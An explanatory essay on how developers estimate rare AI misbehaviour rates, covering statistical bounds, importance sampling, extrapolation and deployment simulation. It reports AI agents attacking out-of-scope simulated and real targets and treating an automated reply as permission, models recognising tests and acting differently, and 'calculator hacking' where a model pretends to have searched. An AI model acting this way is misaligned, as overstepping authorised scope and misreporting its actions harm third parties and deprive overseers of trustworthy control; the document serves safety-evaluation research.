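In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether OpenAI's models stay within their instructions when acting as agents in a simulated cybersecurity exercise. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on simulated software outside the exercise's scope in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed no such attacks, but Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that AISI gave it a smaller set of tests.

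After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet, which nobody had asked it to do. The model often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this reply as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

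The percentages describe a severe test, not ordinary use. OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such activity, were switched off. The models may also have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently, which AISI considers the main limitation of its results. But such behaviour has also occurred outside simulations. AISI has disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and has since examined why Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, pursued a supply-chain attack in that incident.

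The increase from 6.3% to 29.2% may reflect greater skill as well as greater willingness to break rules, because a run counted only if the model completed the attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as the company's first model to reach its Critical level of cybersecurity capability, so earlier models may have attempted some attacks and failed. But AISI also reported that Astra carried out a range of unsanctioned activities at a higher rate than the older models, which suggests that skill at completing attacks doesn't fully explain the increase.

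OpenAI's own tests ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, now the name of its coding agent, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI concluded that Astra was better aligned. Both results could be correct. Most coding tasks presumably give an agent no reason to attack anything, whereas AISI's exercise did, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one type of situation. The reward formula predicts this pattern when a reward is right in most contexts and wrong in a few, but whether this happened with Astra is unknown. OpenAI later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

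OpenAI hasn't published Astra's pretraining data, so outsiders can't count how often it describes a security tester who goes beyond the agreed targets, or one who stays within them. The company attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes ranging from the composition of the pretraining data to the grading used in reinforcement learning. To find out which of these changes altered the rate in AISI's exercise, someone would have to run the same exercise on the base model and after each stage of post-training.

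## How can a rate too low to see in testing be estimated?

A developer can estimate how often a model misbehaves by running it many times and counting the failures. If there are none, the rate is probably below some limit, but a rate below that limit may still mean thousands of failures a day for a popular product.

### What a clean test rules out

Suppose every test has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The chance that n tests produce no failures is

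(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is about e^(−np). This chance is 5% when np is the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. If the rate were higher than 3/n, the tests would have had more than a 95% chance of producing a failure. The rule of three therefore gives 3/n as a 95% upper bound on the rate after n tests without a failure.

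After 10,000 clean tests, the bound is 3 in 10,000. At 10 million calls a day, that allows anywhere from zero to 3,000 failures a day. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests, or three days' worth of calls. The rule also assumes that the developer notices every failure. If the grading software catches only 60% of them, the bound rises from 3 to 5 in 10,000.

The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. The rate in use is a sum over contexts, so a test that leaves out a dangerous context provides no evidence about it. In the maintenance assistant example, 1 call in 1,000 came from a script clearing a full disk. A test of 10,000 runs with the same mix would include that context about 10 times. If all 10 of those runs are clean, the upper bound for that context is 26%. The overall bound is still 3 in 10,000, but a customer who uses the assistant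 mainly to clear full disks could lose files in about one call in four.

If the developer runs all 10,000 tests on full disks instead, the bound for that context falls to 3 in 10,000. The context makes up 1 call in 1,000, so at 10 million calls a day it can contribute at most 3 failures a day. This is far more efficient, but the developer has to know which contexts are dangerous and how often they arise.

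A developer who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results but only 100 independent prompts. Even if no run fails, the model could still fail nearly every time on up to 3% of the prompts that users write.

### What corpus frequency adds

An analyst who has searched the corpus can use the result to set a prior, a distribution that describes which rates seemed plausible before the test. A common choice is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). After k failures in n tests it becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k), so a and b act like counts of earlier failures and successes.

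Suppose one analyst trusts that a behaviour rare in the corpus will be rare in the model's output, and starts from a Beta(1, 999,999) prior, while a sceptical colleague starts from Beta(1, 99). Both then see the same 10,000 tests without a failure.

| Analyst | Mean estimate before the test | Mean estimate after the test | Expected failures a day at 10 million calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1.01 million | 10 |
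| Sceptical | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,100 | 990 |

The final estimates differ a hundredfold, and the whole difference comes from the priors. The test changed the trusting analyst's estimate by only 1%.

The clean test is evidence against the sceptic's prior, under which it had a 1% chance, compared with 99% under the trusting prior. But many other priors make a clean test almost as likely as the trusting prior does. Under Beta(1, 99,999), for example, it had a 91% chance, and the estimate after the test is 1 in 110,000.

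The trusting analyst's prior also gives the corpus search as much weight as about a million clean tests of the model, although the search didn't test any model. An analyst could keep the mean of 1 in a million but give it the weight of only 10,000 tests, using Beta(0.01, 9,999.99). A single failure in 10,000 tests would then raise the estimate about fiftyfold, to 1 in 20,000, whereas the trusting analyst's estimate would only double. The analyst could choose the weight by checking how well corpus frequency predicts the rates of behaviours that are common enough to measure.

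### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A more direct approach is to take many more samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests that used no tricks to get around refusals. They first took one answer per request with greedy decoding, then 10,000 at temperature 1. A separate model judged whether each answer was harmful.

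| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, greedy decoding | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages are shares of requests, so a request counts in the last column even if 9,999 of its answers were safe. In these results, a test with one answer per request misses most of the requests that can get a harmful answer. Taking more samples also changed the ranking of the models. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but with 1,000 it gave them to more.

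With this many samples, even rare mistakes by the judge matter. If it wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests that got only safe answers would appear to have a harmful one. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge was more accurate than this. Even if every flagged answer from that model were a mistake, the error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. Errors at that rate couldn't produce the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, although the judge may make more mistakes on some models' answers than on others'.

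### Importance sampling

A prompt's query-level risk is the probability that it yields a harmful output. Measuring a risk of 1 in 10,000 by ordinary sampling takes tens of thousands of answers per prompt. Angell and colleagues needed fewer because they used importance sampling, a standard statistical method for rare events. They sampled from a less safe variant of the model, which gives harmful answers more often, and corrected for the difference between the two models.

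1. Sample N answers to the prompt from the less safe variant.
2. Judge whether each answer is harmful.
3. For each harmful answer x, use the token probabilities to calculate the probability p(x) that the original model would give it and the probability q(x) that the variant would.
4. Give each harmful answer a weight of p(x)/q(x), and each harmless answer a weight of zero.
5. Average the weights over all N answers.

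The average is an unbiased estimate of the original model's risk, provided the variant can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The variant produces a harmful answer x with probability q(x), so x contributes q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = p(x) to the expected value. Summing p(x) over all harmful answers gives the original model's probability of producing one.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt harmfully 1 time in 10,000 and the variant 1 time in 5, and that every harmful answer is 2,000 times as likely from the variant. In 500 samples, the variant gives about 100 harmful answers, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives the original model's correct risk of 1 in 10,000. If the 500 samples came from the original model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful.

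In practice, some harmful answers become much more likely in the variant than others, so the weights vary. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance of the estimate into two parts, one from how rare the event still is in the variant and one from the unevenness of the weights. Their result can be written as

relative error = √((1 − r + D)/(r × N))

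Here r is the variant's rate of harmful answers, and D is the variance of the weights among those answers, divided by the square of their average. In the example, r is 0.2 and D is zero, so 500 samples give an error of about 9%. Ordinary sampling would need 1.25 million answers to be as precise, 2,500 times as many. If D were 10, the error would be 33%, and ordinary sampling would need about 185 times as many answers to match it. Making the variant more harmful increases r but can also increase D, so the most harmful variant isn't necessarily the best one.

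Angell and colleagues' method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples. It also worked for flattery and invented facts in answers to harmless but leading questions, and it helped most where these were rarest. Uneven weights probably explain part of the gap between this reduction and the ideal one. Another reason is that they checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary samples, which are noisy for risks near 1 in 10,000 and can't confirm anything much lower. One of their estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which no feasible amount of ordinary sampling could check.

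Making the variant requires access to the model's internals, and calculating the weights requires its token probabilities. A developer has both, but an outside tester of a commercial model usually doesn't.

### How far rewording moves the estimate

A precise estimate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the risk from slightly different prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways that kept the meaning and weren't designed to get around refusals. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated risk was 1.3 in 10 million with the original wording and 28% with the most harmful rewording, about two million times as high.

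The highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers also checked by ordinary sampling, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests with the original wording and to 61% with the rewording that had the highest importance-sampling estimate. The share rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B.

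These differences also affect average risk. If users chose evenly among 25 wordings, and one had a 28% risk while the others had almost none, the average risk would be about 1.1%. A developer who tested only a safe wording could underestimate that average by a factor of tens of thousands, however many samples the test used. Testing more prompts is therefore often more useful than measuring one prompt more precisely.

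Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk of unseen prompts. If a share F of prompts have a risk below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds it is 1 − Fⁿ. With 1% of prompts above the threshold, the chance is 63% for 100 new prompts. The researchers estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results for the other 70% well. But they appear to have split the rewordings at random, so for most of the "unseen" prompts, the 30% probably included other wordings of the same request.

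### Extrapolating to the riskiest prompts

A larger deployment includes prompts that are riskier than any in the test. Jones and colleagues forecast how risky the worst ones will be from the way the highest risks grow with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the risk that 1 prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest risk to expect among n prompts. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximum values, suggests that for many distributions the top of the range follows a simple curve:

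−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k)

C and k are positive constants that the researchers fit to the ten highest risks in the test. Suppose, for example, that 1 prompt in 100 has a risk above 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000 has a risk above 1 in 10,000. As n rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, the left side of the formula falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. Under the formula, each further tenfold increase lowers it by another third, to 6.1 for 10,000 prompts and 4.1 for 100,000, which correspond to risks of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 to be over 100 times as risky as the worst in the test.

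Jones and colleagues tested this with requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 others. In most of these tests, they measured risk as the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because they could calculate this without sampling. They evaluated two Claude models from 2024 and the corresponding base models.

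The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If these two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method that assumed a bell curve had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe model look safe. The bell-curve method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

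In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term for the substance. This count is closer to what a developer wants to know. They included only substances for which no prompt in the test had a risk above 50%. They then forecast whether any prompt in the larger set would exceed 50%, and were correct 75% of the time.

The method requires test prompts from the same distribution as the prompts in use, though they don't have to include the worst ones. The experiments met this requirement by design, because one model wrote all the prompts for a given substance. Real users, however, may change their prompts in response to the model's answers. The forecasts also covered at most three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion in use would mean forecasting across six, and there is no direct evidence that the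 curve holds that far.

### Extrapolating from a less safe variant

Another approach extrapolates from a less safe variant instead of reweighting its answers. The evaluator blends the original model with the variant in different proportions and measures the rate of harmful answers in the blends where that rate is high enough to see. Suppose the rate is 30% when the original model makes up a quarter of the blend, 3% when it makes up half and 0.3% when it makes up three quarters. Each step reduces the rate tenfold, so the rate for the original model alone should be about 0.03%.

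On Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, this method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and also did better than importance sampling. The task was to take harmful requests that had produced no harmful answers in 100 samples and identify those that would produce at least one in 100,000. The figure of 30 therefore measures how well the method separated riskier prompts from safer ones, not how accurately it estimated each rate. The straight line through the logarithms of the rates is also only an observed pattern, and it could bend at rates too low to check.

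### Failures that the variant does not share

The main objection to using a variant is that it may fail in different ways from the original model. For example, a coding agent might delete a user's files with an *rm* command once in a million tasks and with a Python script once in 100,000, so the true rate is 1.1 in 100,000. The less safe variant might delete files with *rm* in half of its tasks, but with a Python script only once in 10 million.

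An evaluator who takes 1,000 samples from the variant will see about 500 deletions with *rm*, each with a weight of 2 in a million, and will estimate a rate of 1 in a million, which is eleven times too low. Blending the models has the same problem, because the visible failures all involve *rm* and extrapolating their trend also gives 1 in a million.

Importance sampling is still unbiased in this example, but an evaluator who runs it once will almost certainly get an underestimate. In about one in 10,000 evaluations, a Python deletion will appear among the variant's 1,000 samples, and its weight of 100 will raise the estimate to 10%. The average over all evaluations is correct because a few enormous overestimates like this balance thousands of underestimates.

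The problem isn't visible in the sample either. Every weight in the typical evaluation is the same, so D appears to be zero and the estimate looks very precise. Yang and colleagues make the general point that an evaluator can't use the observed weights to certify that the variant covers failures nobody has observed. More samples from the same variant would help only if there were millions of them.

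Their own method adjusts the variant in stages while monitoring the weights, and it can start without any examples of the failure. They tested it on more than 300 harmless events, such as the appearance of a particular token, in models of about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. The researchers had independently estimated the probabilities of all these events, some as low as 1 in a billion. For token events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, including the computation needed to prepare the variant. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates for these rare events were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average.

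This is the best evidence so far that estimates of such low rates can be roughly right, but the events were simple and the researchers knew what to look for. The method needs a signal that points towards the failure, and Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error in that signal. The evaluator wastes some samples if the signal also points towards harmless behaviour, and the estimate may leave out some of the ways a failure can happen if the signal misses them. For instance, a signal based on *rm* commands would miss the Python deletions in the example.

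### Estimates without an example of the failure

Some researchers have tried to avoid this problem by estimating a rate without finding any failures. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes experiments published in 2024 by Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They estimated how often random prompts would lead tiny models, with one, two or four layers, to produce a particular next token. The models used greedy decoding, so a given prompt always produced the same next token. The true rates were between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, and each method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

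One type of method used importance sampling to find prompts that made the token more likely. The other extrapolated from the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output) in ordinary cases. The better of the two extrapolation methods split each set of activations into two parts and assumed the parts were independent. It could then combine every first part with every second part, turning 65,000 real cases into about four billion artificial ones, and count how many of those would produce the token.

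Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation, but ARC considers extrapolation promising because in some cases nobody can find an example to sample. For instance, a cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen string is practically impossible, but the probability that a random input produces it can be estimated as 1 in 2²⁵⁶ by treating the bits as random and independent. It is unknown whether assuming independence also works for a harmful plan inside a large model. The experiments covered only single tokens, which a simple filter could block.

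### Forecasts from real traffic

Developers can make their tests resemble real use by starting from past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes recent ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying details, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Another model checks the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the company applies the same checks to the new model's real answers.

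The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The table gives some results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.8 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
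| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast across several releases was off by a factor of 1.5. These forecasts were far more accurate than the extrapolations to very rare events, but they covered behaviours common enough to count.

The forecasts were also better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Among the kinds of disallowed content that both methods covered, 13 rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5 between releases. The forecasts got the direction right for 12 of them (92%), and the usual tests for 7 (54%).

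However, averaged over all 20 behaviours, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that it would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. Many of the rates had hardly changed, so that assumption was often close. The forecasts were more accurate than the assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Behaviours that change this much matter most in deciding whether to release a model.

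The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Most of the large errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

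OpenAI registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 before the release, but afterwards improved the simulation and replaced them. Nobody on the team had looked at the outcomes by then, although the researchers later corrected some errors in the comparison methods. OpenAI was testing its own products, and outsiders can't repeat the results without its conversations. With 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error was a factor of 2.4 instead of 1.75, which is still good enough for a rough outside check.

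Another advantage of real conversations is that models can often recognise artificial tests and may behave differently in them. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of those from simulated ones.

Agents are harder to simulate, because letting an unreleased model run commands on live systems could cause the damage that the developer is trying to predict. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the researchers gave another model access to a copy of the code and had it imitate the results of the agent's commands. A model used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones did no better than chance. Simulation could let a developer estimate how often an agent would delete the wrong files,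 without putting any real files at risk.

None of these methods can measure very low rates. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. At 10 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would still occur nearly 50 times a day. The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has thought to look for. Williams and colleagues assumed that their search would find a new kind only if it appeared at least 10 times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for up to ten such kinds, they calculated that they could rule out only rates above about 1 in 35,000.

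To estimate lower rates, they suggest including more of the conversations in which a model is likely to misbehave, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. This is importance sampling applied to prompts instead of answers, and it has the same weakness, because a developer can only include more of the situations that already look risky. Old conversations also can't show how a model will use a tool that earlier models didn't have.
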